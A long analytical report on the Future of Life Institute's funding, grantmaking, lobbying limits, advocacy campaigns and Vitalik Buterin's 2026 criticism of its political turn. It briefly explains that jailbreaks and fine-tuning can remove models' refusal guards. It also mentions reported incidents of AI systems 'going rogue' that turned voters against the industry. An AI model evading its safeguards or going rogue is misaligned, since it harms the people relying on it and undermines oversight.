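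One grant from 2023 fits badly with the idea that FLI was widening the debate. FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". Advocates have good practical reasons to agree on a message, but the field's second patron was funding an effort to make its groups sound more alike, and Deborah Raji had complained to Politico that they were already too alike.

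A second funder is useful even when it supports the same groups as the first. A research group with grants from both FLI and Coefficient Giving can lose one and survive, which should make its director a little more willing to disagree with either funder. But because of this overlap, FLI's early grants are weak evidence that the gift brought in new groups. The Utah and family-policy grants are better evidence, since both went to organisations well outside the research groups that dominate the 2023 list.

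### The Nya Dagbladet affair

FLI's best-known attempt to fund somebody outside that circle went badly. In 2022 the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which shares its leadership with the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet, asked FLI to fund a media project, and FLI sent it a letter of intent that August. On 13 January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which had identified the newspaper as far-right, reported that FLI had offered the foundation $100,000.

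FLI answered five days later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), it divides its process into seven steps:

1. FLI receives the proposal.
2. Staff evaluate and vet it.
3. FLI decides that it intends to make a grant.
4. It tells the applicant so.
5. It carries out further checks on the applicant.
6. It sends a binding grant agreement.
7. It pays.

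The foundation's proposal passed step 4 in August but failed at step 5 in November, and FLI paid nothing. FLI says it rejected the proposal well before Expo first contacted it on 15 December. Vice reported that FLI had revoked a grant agreement, and FLI replied that it had never issued one. If FLI's dates are right, press attention did not cause the rejection, though it probably led FLI to explain it publicly.

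FLI said that its first screening had classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment. It had liked that the newspaper was one of few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. It blamed its mistake partly on the newspaper for playing down its extremism, and partly on public debate, in which people use labels like "far-right" so loosely that FLI had learned to doubt them. During later checks, staff found that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart to preserve their cultures. They might have found this in August if they had read the newspaper carefully.

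There was also a family connection, since Max Tegmark's brother, a journalist, had written for the newspaper. Tegmark wrote on the EA Forum that his brother had never worked there and that the paper had never paid him, and FLI added that the proposal asked for no money for his brother. These replies address the charge that the family stood to profit, but not whether the connection made the paper seem more respectable than it was. FLI did not say in its statement whether Tegmark had stayed out of the decision.

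FLI promised more internal review, and outside review in some cases. It also said it would ask for information about an applicant's staff and history before moving a proposal forward, unless the applicant was "already well-known to FLI" or clearly above suspicion, like a major university. This is a sensible response to the mistake, but it puts the extra work on applicants FLI doesn't know, whom a second funder would need to reach to broaden the field. FLI has since funded a faith group and a family-policy institute, so the new checks have not excluded all unfamiliar applicants.

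### How much money left the group?

In some years, FLI's transfers to related organisations far exceed all its other grants. The table separates them from outside grants as far as the records allow. The 2021 figures come from FLI's return as reproduced by Intellispect, another charity database.

| Year | Total grants | To related organisations or an FLI-advised fund | To others |
|---|---|---|---|
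| 2021 | $13.5 million | $13.25 million | $0.3 million |
| 2022 | $372.7 million | At least $187.6 million | Up to $185.1 million, with no clear trail |
| 2023 | $9.9 million | $6.5 million | $3.4 million |
| 2024 (US organisations only) | $6.3 million | $0.2 million | $6.1 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | None disclosed | Up to $26.7 million |

In 2021, the year of the $25 million announcement, the only outside organisation on FLI's US grant list was The Future Society, which got $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. The rest of the list was the $10 million payment to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $3.25 million for the Improve the News Foundation, which is related to FLI.

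The 2023 row contains a discrepancy because FLI listed $8.6 million in grants to outside organisations for that year, but its accounts can include at most $3.4 million of them. Grantable counts only four grants to US organisations on the 2023 return, including the $6.5 million transfer to Lightcone. FLI may have booked some of the 16 listed grants in 2022, and the donor-advised fund at the community foundation probably paid for others. FLI's annual report calls each sum an "amount recommended". Donors to donor-advised funds do recommend grants, but FLI uses the same words for grants it may have paid itself.

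Similarly, FLI names the University of Virginia as a 2024 grantee, for the economist Anton Korinek's research on advanced AI, but the university is not among the ten largest recipients on FLI's tax return for that year, where the tenth received only $15,000. FLI's own accounts therefore seem to understate the outside giving it directs, at least for these two years.

In 2025 most of the money probably did go to outsiders. US accounting rules require charities to disclose significant transactions with related organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year list shared payroll and consulting costs and $45.2 million that FLI received from Lightcone, but no grants from FLI to related organisations. The accounts don't name the recipients of the $26.7 million, but FLI's 2025 tax return will have to name the American ones.

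### How large is FLI next to the other two funders?

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, SFF is Tallinn's main channel for giving and distributed $34.3 million in 2025. That figure is second-hand, and not all of the money went to AI. Of the $51 million Tallinn gave in 2024, 86% was for AI safety, according to the same site. At that rate, SFF's AI grants in 2025 would have come to about $30 million, slightly more than FLI's grants for all purposes.

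Coefficient Giving's AI total is harder to determine because it depends on which grants count. For instance, Open Philanthropy filed an $822,620 grant for a research fellowship in Cambridge under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a category whose name does not include AI. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them within five months, one and a half times what FLI gave away in total that year.

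If Coefficient Giving is the largest of the three funders, it gave at least as much as SFF, so FLI's share of their combined total was at most 28%. The next table shows FLI's share if Coefficient Giving gave more than SFF, counting all of FLI's and SFF's grants as AI grants.

| If Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 were | FLI's share of the three funders' total |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 24% |
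| $100 million | 17% |
| $200 million | 10% |
| $400 million | 6% |

The first row's figure for Coefficient Giving is probably too low, since the technical call would leave only $10 million for policy work, training and everything else. A share between 6% and 17% seems more likely for FLI. Its real share of AI funding may be lower, because some of its grants concern nuclear war, or higher, if the donor-advised fund paid for grants that FLI's accounts omit.

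FLI recorded $3.4 million in outside grants in its 2023 accounts, and even the full $8.6 million on its list would have made it a minor funder that year. It became a sizeable alternative only recently, and its spending could fall as quickly as it rose. Lightcone supplied over 99% of FLI's income in 2025, and all other donors together gave less than $40,000.

### Could a group live on FLI's money?

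A small group could rely on FLI's grants alone for a while. The median institutional grant in 2023 was about $430,000, which would pay for about three people for a year if each costs $150,000 with overheads. FAR AI's grant would have paid for twelve. FLI's 2025 budget would cover about 50 grants at the 2023 average of $537,000. An organisation that needs $10 million a year would be harder to support, since it would take more than a third of everything FLI gives.

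FLI renews some grants. The Foresight Institute received money in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.5 million in general support in 2024 and another general-support grant in 2025, and is perhaps the best example of a new organisation that FLI has helped to keep running. But 13 of the 16 recipients from 2023 do not reappear among the institutional grantees that FLI names for the next two years. Some may have won money through a call or received it from the donor-advised fund. Even so, an organisation funded in 2023 could not safely assume it would get another grant.

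FLI's grants are harder to get than one would expect from the totals. A group that Coefficient Giving has refused can't simply send FLI the same proposal. It has to wait for a call that suits its work or hope that FLI's staff notice it, and every programme that FLI now lists has closed, finished or allocated its money. Open calls also tend to fund defined projects, so a group that won $200,000 for a study of concentrated power would still need another funder to cover its rent.

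FLI also refuses to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment, and it requires grantees to work "peacefully and lawfully". This rule is unlikely to affect most organisations, but it could exclude protest groups that block the entrances of AI companies, even if they do so peacefully. Those groups are among the ones a cautious funder would be most likely to refuse.

Groups can also apply to SFF, but the donor behind it, Tallinn, also votes on the boards of FLI and Lightcone. Nothing suggests that he has ever used these positions to exclude a group, and FLI's staff and other directors may well disagree with him about a particular applicant. Still, a group that had offended both Coefficient Giving and Tallinn would have a much narrower second funding base than one that had offended only Coefficient Giving.

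The existence of FLI's money is probably less helpful to groups that still depend on Coefficient Giving. Before a group risks its grant by making a demand its main funder dislikes, it needs some idea of whether FLI would replace the money, but it usually can't apply to FLI to find out.

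## What has been spent on lobbying and public campaigns?

FLI spends far more on public campaigns than on lobbying. It discloses $300,000 to $400,000 a year in US federal lobbying. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, and in February 2026 it announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. Tax law explains much of the difference. A charity's lobbying limit stops growing once its budget reaches $17 million, and most of FLI's attempts to change public opinion don't legally count as lobbying.

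### How much may a charity spend on lobbying?

One of two tests limits how much a US charity can lobby. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does, a standard that Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague. The charity can instead elect the expenditure test, which sets a dollar limit. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity elects this test by filing Form 5768, and the election stands until the charity revokes it.

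Under the expenditure test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. If it spends *E* dollars in a year, and *E* is more than $1.5 million, its limit is the smaller of these two amounts:

- $1,000,000
- $225,000 + 0.05 × (*E* − $1,500,000)

Only a quarter of the limit may go on appeals to the public, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

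FLI spent $46,191,762 in 2025. The formula gives $225,000 + 0.05 × $44,691,762, or about $2.46 million, so the $1 million cap applies, and FLI could use at most $250,000 of that $1 million for public appeals. More than half of its spending was grants, but the remaining $19.5 million is enough to reach the cap without them.

| Year | FLI's spending | Result of the formula | Lobbying limit | Part available for public appeals |
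|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $468,809 | $93,762 | $93,762 | $23,440 |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $965,728 | $965,728 | $241,432 |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $1,019,953 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $2,459,588 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |

Buterin's gift raised FLI's lobbying limit roughly tenfold, but most of that increase came with the first $17 million of yearly spending. Although FLI's budget nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, its limit rose by only about $34,000. To spend more on politics than the limit allows, FLI has to fund activities that do not count as lobbying.

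A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. It can also lose its exemption if its lobbying over a four-year period exceeds 150% of its limits for those years, and the Code of Federal Regulations applies the same rule separately to public appeals. For a charity whose limits are at the cap every year, the four-year thresholds are $6 million for all lobbying and $1.5 million for public appeals. FLI probably couldn't raise its limit by lobbying through Lightcone or FLF, because the regulations have special rules for affiliated groups of charities.

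All this applies to FLI only if it has elected the expenditure test. Charities report their lobbying in Schedule C of Form 990, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), but ProPublica's summaries of FLI's returns omit that schedule, so FLI's choice remains unconfirmed. The election would give FLI a definite spending limit. The default test has no dollar cap, so a charity with a $46 million budget might hope to spend more than $1 million without breaching it, but it could not know in advance how much was too much.

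FLI may also have a related organisation that can lobby freely. FLI's 2025 accounts list a non-profit called Future of Life Action and Research, whose board includes Anthony Aguirre. American advocacy groups often put "Action" in the name of a 501(c)(4), but the accounts do not give this organisation's tax category. It was probably doing very little, since it owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs at the end of 2025, compared with $959,308 owed by FLF.

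### Why do most advertisements and open letters not count?

For a charity that has made the 501(h) election, lobbying has a narrow meaning. The Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2018) defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that expresses such a view and includes a call to action, such as asking people to phone their senator.

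An advertisement that warns about AI and demands "safety standards" without mentioning a bill meets neither definition of lobbying. It could cost $8 million without adding to the charity's lobbying total. An open letter asking companies to stop training large models also doesn't count, because it mentions no legislation.

An ad's wording can greatly affect how much tax FLI owes. Suppose FLI spent $8 million in one year on ads that named a bill and asked viewers to call their legislators. It would exceed its limit for public appeals by $7.75 million and owe about $1.9 million in tax, all of which it could avoid by removing the bill's name. The spending would also be more than five times the four-year total at which a charity can lose its tax exemption.

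FLI can still get its audience to lobby cheaply. Visitors to its campaign page, *Protect what's human*, can sign up for "action alerts". An alert that asks them to write to a legislator about a bill would count as lobbying, but an email costs very little to send. Most of the money goes on finding people who will read it, and general advertising can do that without counting toward the lobbying limit.

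### How much lobbying has FLI disclosed?

Secondary sites that compile US lobbying filings put FLI's federal lobbying at $310,000 for 2024. One such site, congress.wiki, lists about $450,000 through the law firm Dentons from the end of 2024 to March 2026. That total appears to cover five quarterly filings, which would average about $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 for 2025.

The registration is for "artificial intelligence policy issues", and the filings in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* record contacts with the House of Representatives. The lobbyists include a former staff assistant to two Democratic senators and a former special assistant to the secretary of transportation.

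| Period | Where | Disclosed lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US, federal | $310,000 |
| 2024 | European Union | €446,619 |
| 2025 | US, federal, through Dentons | About $360,000 |
| 2025 | Germany | €0 |
| January–March 2026 | US, federal, through Dentons | About $90,000 |

The European figure comes from FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. It includes staff salaries and fees to Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy. FLI reported that six people worked on EU advocacy, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff. FLI didn't have to give a spending figure, because the register stopped requiring lobbying budgets from non-commercial groups in September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*.

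Industry spends far more than FLI on lobbying in Brussels. LobbyControl (2026) counted 173 companies and trade associations that each declare at least €1 million a year for lobbying the EU, and together they declare €381.75 million. FLI spends about 0.1% of that, though most of the industry total is unrelated to AI.

The figure of zero for Germany is harder to take literally, because FLI's entry in the German lobby register names three people who represent it, including Max Tegmark, and describes occasional events and meetings with members of parliament. The entry lists one specific proposal, a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI may have recorded the cost of this work under another heading, or rounded the cost of a few meetings down to zero.

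Another reason these figures understate FLI's political work is that US federal filings cover only contact with Congress and federal officials. They leave out state legislatures, where FLI ran its main American campaign in 2024. Still, FLI seems to have had room under the $1 million charity limit. Its American and European disclosures for 2024 total roughly $800,000, which would be below the limit even if all of the European spending counted.

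### Did FLI move from funding research to advocacy?

In its accounts for 2022 and 2023, the Future of Life Institute reported spending a little over $5 million a year on programmes other than grants. This spending reached $17.6 million in 2025. The next table uses the audited accounts, except for the last two 2024 figures, which are estimates from rounded percentages the institute published before its audit.

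| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 9.9 | 8.4 | 26.7 |
| Programmes other than grants | 5.4 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| Media and outreach | Not published | About 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Contract and professional fees | Not published | About 2.3 | 6.5 |

FLI tripled both its media budget and its grants in a year, so advocacy did not replace grantmaking. The shift away from research is clearer in FLI's choice of grantees.

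The $17.6 million paid for advocacy, but also for the staff who run FLI's grant programmes, its research and its podcast. The $6.5 million for contract and professional fees combines $4.4 million in legal and professional fees, $2.0 million in contracts and awards, and a small amount for accounting. Dentons' federal lobbying would account for about 6% of those fees. FLI paid one of its own directors almost as much, $333,185, in consulting fees.

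The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported spending a combined $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy in 2024, or 31% of its total spending. This includes work in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento, and on military AI. FLI does not publish budgets for the individual campaigns within that total.

### The EU AI Act

FLI's longest legislative campaign concerned the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The German Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) includes an entry in which FLI stated its aim that the law regulate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots. The final Act does regulate them.

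FLI says it "helped shape" the law, and there is some reason to believe it. It worked on the Act for years, had staff in Europe, and supported allies there. After an early grant to The Future Society, it gave the group another €365,000 in 2023, or 18% of the group's budget. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave The Future Society €377,000 that year. That money may have come from FLI's donor-advised fund, but many other donors use the same foundation.

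The claim is still hard to test. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, which gave lawmakers a reason to cover general-purpose models independent of FLI's lobbying. Many other groups also asked for these models to be covered. FLI can fairly say that it raised the issue and got the result it wanted, but not that Europe would have left these models unregulated without it.

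Since then FLI has worked on how the Act applies. In 2025 it asked that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models require testing by qualified, independent outsiders, according to the German Bundestag's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). It also runs the AI Act Explorer, a website for reading the law, and a newsletter about it. Officials and companies use both, and neither would normally count as lobbying.

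### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed, according to Longterm Wiki. The letter drew heavy press coverage, but no laboratory paused.

FLI hasn't published the cost of the letter, but its accounts suggest the cost was small. Spending on programmes other than grants rose by only about $300,000 between 2022 and 2023, and that increase also reflects any other changes to those programmes. A letter needs a website, some staff time and well-known people willing to sign. FLI produced one in 2015, before it had any paid staff.

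This makes the letter weak evidence for what Buterin's money achieved. FLI could probably have afforded it without him. The gift may have helped indirectly, because it paid for the communications and policy staff who dealt with the attention afterwards. But the letter became famous more because of its signatories and its timing, two weeks after GPT-4's release.

FLI used the method again in 2025, when it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that would far outperform humans). More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on it. Other projects have also gained publicity cheaply. In 2024 FLI offered $70,000 in prizes for creative work about superintelligence and received more than 180 entries, including films, games and graphic novels. It awarded $20,000 of the prize money to *Writing Doom*, a short film about television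 writers trying to make a superintelligent villain plausible.

The laboratories refused the 2023 letter's request, but as publicity the letter was probably the most cost-effective thing FLI has done. It got newspapers and politicians to discuss a halt to AI development, for less than the price of a short television campaign. No one can say how much of the later discussion would have happened anyway.

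### Bills in California and Washington

FLI's main American cause in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. FLI attributed the bill's progress to a broad coalition that included labour unions and prominent artists. FLI was one member of that coalition, so it deserves a share of the credit for the bill's passage through the legislature.

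FLI also ran the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes with Control AI, Encode and the National Organization for Women. It aimed to make everyone in the supply chain liable for a harmful deepfake, including the companies whose models produce it. FLI, assessing its own work, writes that the campaign played an "instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047 and in Senate debates over preemption, which is federal law that stops states from making their own rules. A deepfake campaign is an odd way to help pass a bill about catastrophic risk. The connection may be that the campaign and the bill both aimed to put legal duties on AI model developers, and deepfakes are much easier to explain to voters.

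In 2024 FLI gave Encode $250,000 in general support, which Encode could spend as it chose. FLI's own lobbying disclosures would not show how Encode used the money, so a total based only on those filings will miss some of the political work that FLI helps fund.

FLI was already buying issue ads on WJLA, a Washington television station, in the autumn of 2024, according to the FCC's *Political Files*, which record broadcasters' sales of political advertising. The station reaches congressional staff and federal officials, so the ads were probably meant for them rather than for Californians.

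### "Protect What's Human"

FLI launched its largest known advertising campaign on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. A press report, *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), called it an "$8m advertising blitz", but FLI said only that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", starting with a six- to seven-figure sum in each state (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

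North Carolina is the only state whose campaign budget is public. FLI allotted $1.2 million, or about 11 cents per resident, for television, streaming and online ads there, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). If the other four states got the same amount, the total would be $6 million, more than FLI spent on all its media and outreach in 2025.

The two ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters, and parents talking to their children. The ads contrast tools that helped people with machines meant to replace them, and one ends with the line "the hands who built this country must build what comes next". The published text doesn't mention extinction or any bill, and because no bill is mentioned, the ads don't count toward the lobbying limit.

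Leaving out extinction may reflect what voters care about. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships. Aguirre has been open about his larger concern, telling Cardinal & Pine that AI poses risks "to the human race as a whole" and that there was "a year or two" to get control of it. At a minimum, he wants outside safety tests before an AI system goes on sale, similar to those for new drugs.

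The policy Aguirre wants would address both the harms to jobs and families in FLI's ads and the catastrophes the group was founded to prevent. FLI worries about both, although its choice of ad topics can look a little evasive. A viewer who supports testing because of chatbots and children would be supporting much the same law as one worried about catastrophe.

It is too early to credit the campaign with any legislation. FLI said at the launch that large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI, so the ads were meant to get legislators to act on that support. Measuring their effect would require comparing legislators' actions in these states with those in similar states without ads, and other events in 2026 would make even that comparison unreliable. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, for example, Hashim and Irwin (2026) explained voters'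 turn against the AI industry's political campaign by pointing to incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue.

All five states elect a US senator in November 2026, which may be why FLI chose them. At the launch, FLI complained that ordinary people's views were missing from "the 2026 election conversation". But about two-thirds of states have a Senate election that year, so the overlap is only mild evidence. FLI also promised to show how policymakers were "at odds with their constituents". It has to be careful, because an ad criticising a named senator shortly before an election could count as opposing a candidate.

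### How does this compare with election money?

FLI's campaign is small compared with what others have raised for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, announced more than $100 million in funding from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

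| Organisation | Purpose | Amount | Could a charity do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, "Protect What's Human" | Issue ads for regulation | Up to $8 million | Yes, without limit if the ads avoid bills and candidates |
| Build American AI | Issue ads for federal rules in place of state ones | At least $10 million planned | Yes, on the same terms |
| Public First Action | Lobbying and public education for AI safety | $40 million from Anthropic | Only in part, since its lobbying would have to stay within the limits |
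| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Elections | $28.4 million spent by mid-October 2026 | No |
| Tomorrow Together | Elections, for candidates who favour AI safety | $4 million announced | No |
| Guardrails Alliance | Elections, against Leading the Future's candidates | $1.2 million spent | No |

Build American AI, the non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, is the closest industry counterpart to FLI's campaign. It planned to spend eight figures on issue ads by the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It does not have to disclose its donors.

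Leading the Future has been weaker than its announcement suggested. Hashim and Irwin report that it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by 16 October 2026 and had a little over $20 million left, which together is about half of the amount announced. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and some of the other missing money may have gone on running costs or never arrived. The super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, who lost to an opponent who has since also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

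The money on the other side comes largely from Anthropic and its staff. Anthropic gave Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million later. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Anthropic's terms forbid the group to spend any of this money supporting or opposing candidates. Public First Action is linked to super PACs that do support candidates, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of them. Anthropic's restriction is weaker than it seems, because a group whose policy work is already funded can ask its other donors for election money. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 1047.

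Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is five times the most FLI said it would spend on its ads, so by 2026 Buterin's gift was no longer the only large source of money for AI safety advocacy outside Coefficient Giving. FLI takes no money from AI companies, so it can criticise Anthropic's products without risking its income, which would be harder for Public First Action.

FLI's money also has a permanent legal restriction that Anthropic's does not. As charities, FLI and Lightcone may not give to a super PAC or pay for election ads. They also can't get around this by giving through a 501(c)(4), because a charity's grant to such a group must be for something the charity could lawfully fund itself. Buterin has objected to FLI's political spending, but even if he had encouraged it, the law would stop FLI from countering Leading the Future with election spending of its own. FLI's directors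 may give their own money to super PACs, and anyone else who wants to fund one has to raise new money, as the safety-minded PACs have done.

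## How much influence does Buterin have over the Institute?

Buterin has very little influence over FLI. He gave up control of the money when he handed over the tokens, and FLI has kept campaigning despite his public criticism of it in March 2026. Four of FLI's own directors, through the Lightcone Foundation, hold the power that a yearly funder would have had. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, led the first large investment in Anthropic, which is a stronger reason to question FLI's independence than Buterin's gift.

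### Buterin's statement of 13 March 2026

Buterin described his history with FLI in a long post on X. According to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*, he wanted to correct the record because other users had been citing his gift to tie him to FLI's "various policy actions".

Buterin first explained why he gave. In 2021 FLI showed him a roadmap for reducing all the major existential risks, including those from biology, nuclear weapons and AI. The roadmap also covered work on peace and on "pro-epistemics", his term for helping people find out the truth when others are trying to mislead them. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes this part of the post at length.

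Buterin wrote that FLI later went through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. FLI justified the change by saying that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was advancing fast, and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*). FLI did not immediately answer Malwa's request for comment, but Aguirre gave a similar reason for urgency, saying there was "a year or two" to get control of AI.

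Buterin accepts that the risks are serious but objects to coordinated political action with "big money pools". He fears it will cause a backlash and solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends that.

His example is biosafety. As he describes it, FLI mainly wants to build guards into AI models and into machines that synthesise biological material, so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. He thinks people will get around the guards with jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules) or fine-tuning (further training, which can remove the rules). He seems to argue that a government relying on guards alone will want to ban open-source AI, because people can get past the guards in any model they can download and alter, and that it may then decide to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and stop anybody else from catching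 up. Buterin thinks this would turn the rest of the world into an enemy.

He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their national security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology, even though those agencies can be a source of the danger. He cited leaks from government laboratories. A biosafety law with such an exemption would bind universities and small companies but not military laboratories.

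The post was only a partial break with FLI. Buterin praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports, for uniting conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders in several countries. He also liked FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He ended by wishing FLI well and advising it to be careful, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026).

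### Is defensive technology a better plan?

Buterin calls his own approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, depending on the context. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, and to publish the designs so that nobody controls them. His examples include air filtration, early detection of pandemics, and secure computer hardware, which gets a large part of the roughly $40 million he recently committed to this work.

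For biosafety, this answers both of his objections well. Air filters in a school or an office reduce the spread of an airborne virus whether it came from a terrorist with a jailbroken model, an exempt government laboratory or a bat, and they can be installed without a treaty.

Buterin's plan is a weaker answer to the danger that worries FLI most, an AI system that people can no longer control. Clean air wouldn't help with that. Secure hardware would help somewhat, by making it harder for such a system to break into other computers, but replacing the world's insecure hardware would take many years. If Aguirre is right that only "a year or two" is left, most of the defences will arrive too late, and only laws or a halt could work fast enough. With 20 years to prepare, Buterin's plan looks much better, and his worry that governments will keep any emergency powers they are given looks much more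 convincing.

His criticism of guards is also weaker than it seems. A guard that an expert can remove will still stop many people who aren't experts, and a government can require both guards and filters. Buterin may agree, since he warned against "putting all your eggs into this strategy". FLI doesn't seem to be doing that, as it has also asked for outside safety tests, liability when a model produces a harmful deepfake, and a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition should worry him most, because to enforce it, governments would have to monitor anyone with enough computing power, and they would be tempted to exempt their own agencies.

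Buterin has developed the argument since. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), published on 1 December, describes his objections to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead in AI, press for a worldwide halt and share out the gains later. He thinks the plan needs three doubtful things to be true:

- People can align a very powerful system, which means making it reliably pursue the goals they intend.
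- They can separate what the system is able to do from what makes it safe.
- The leading laboratory can keep control while rivals are racing to catch up.

If several laboratories adopted the plan at once, each would treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the plan would become another race. Buterin instead suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) between jurisdictions so that no organisation held the full set. One option he offered employees who consider the work too dangerous was to quit and publicly explain why. Explaining a resignation publicly is also cultural action, so he seems to object less to public persuasion than to the amount of money FLI spends on it.

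### What power did Buterin give up?

A yearly funder who disliked FLI's turn to politics could have asked for changes and stopped paying if FLI refused. Buterin had already given his money, so he could only complain. He raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before he went public, and FLI carried on.

| | A yearly funder | Buterin since 2021 | Lightcone's directors |
|---|---|---|---|
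| Can withhold FLI's next payment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can attach conditions to new money | Yes | Only if he gives again | Yes |
| Can vote on FLI's plans | Usually not | No | Yes, as directors of FLI |
| Can criticise FLI in public | Yes, and can threaten to leave | Yes, with nothing to threaten | Yes, though they would be criticising their own decisions |

FLI would have found it very hard to ignore Buterin if he had given the same $540 million in ten equal yearly payments, starting in May 2021. By March 2026 he would have made five payments and could have withheld the remaining $270 million. That is more than the about $180 million that FLI and Lightcone together had at the end of 2024, by the low estimate.

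Buterin could hardly have spread the gift over later payments, however, because he thought SHIB was a bubble that would soon burst, and any tokens he kept might have become worthless. His hurry probably shaped the gift more than any theory about how donors should treat charities.

CryptoRelief, which received the other half of the donated tokens, spent part of the proceeds on medical infrastructure and used another part to support Balvi, which Malwa describes as Buterin's own research initiative. Buterin therefore regained a say over some of the money he had given to CryptoRelief, but he has no say over FLI's money. The $40 million he has committed to secure hardware and similar work is about 7% of what FLI raised from his tokens, and less than FLI spent in 2025.

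There is no sign that his post made FLI retreat. In November 2026 FLI still listed "Protect What's Human" among its recent projects, and its chair and president had joined a new campaign against Anthropic. The criticism also could not have done much harm to FLI's finances. If it had driven away every donor except Lightcone, FLI would have lost less than $40,000 a year at the 2025 level, under 0.1% of its spending.

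The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the gift unconditional and says that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. That account therefore seems right. A donor with real influence behind the scenes would have had little reason to make the complaint on X. Buterin does have better access than a member of the public, since FLI evidently explained its change of course to him. He may also have encouraged its concern about concentrated power, but many others share that concern, and FLI could easily have come to it without him.

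Buterin could regain leverage over FLI if it needs more money. On the low estimate, its reserves could run out in late 2028. FLI would then need another very large gift, and Buterin would be an obvious person to ask. Directors who expected to ask him would have a motive to avoid offending him now, though nothing FLI did in 2026 suggests that they are trying to.

### Who can question a change of course?

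Once Buterin could no longer stop paying FLI, he also lost his reason to check its plans. Open Philanthropy checked the 2015 research grants by taking part in the review and later publishing its own assessment. Nobody outside FLI has a comparable role for Buterin's much larger gift.

The law is a weak substitute for donor control. A US charity must spend an unrestricted gift on its charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can intervene if it doesn't. But public education about AI is well within FLI's purposes, so the authorities have no grounds to object to a move from funding research to buying television ads.

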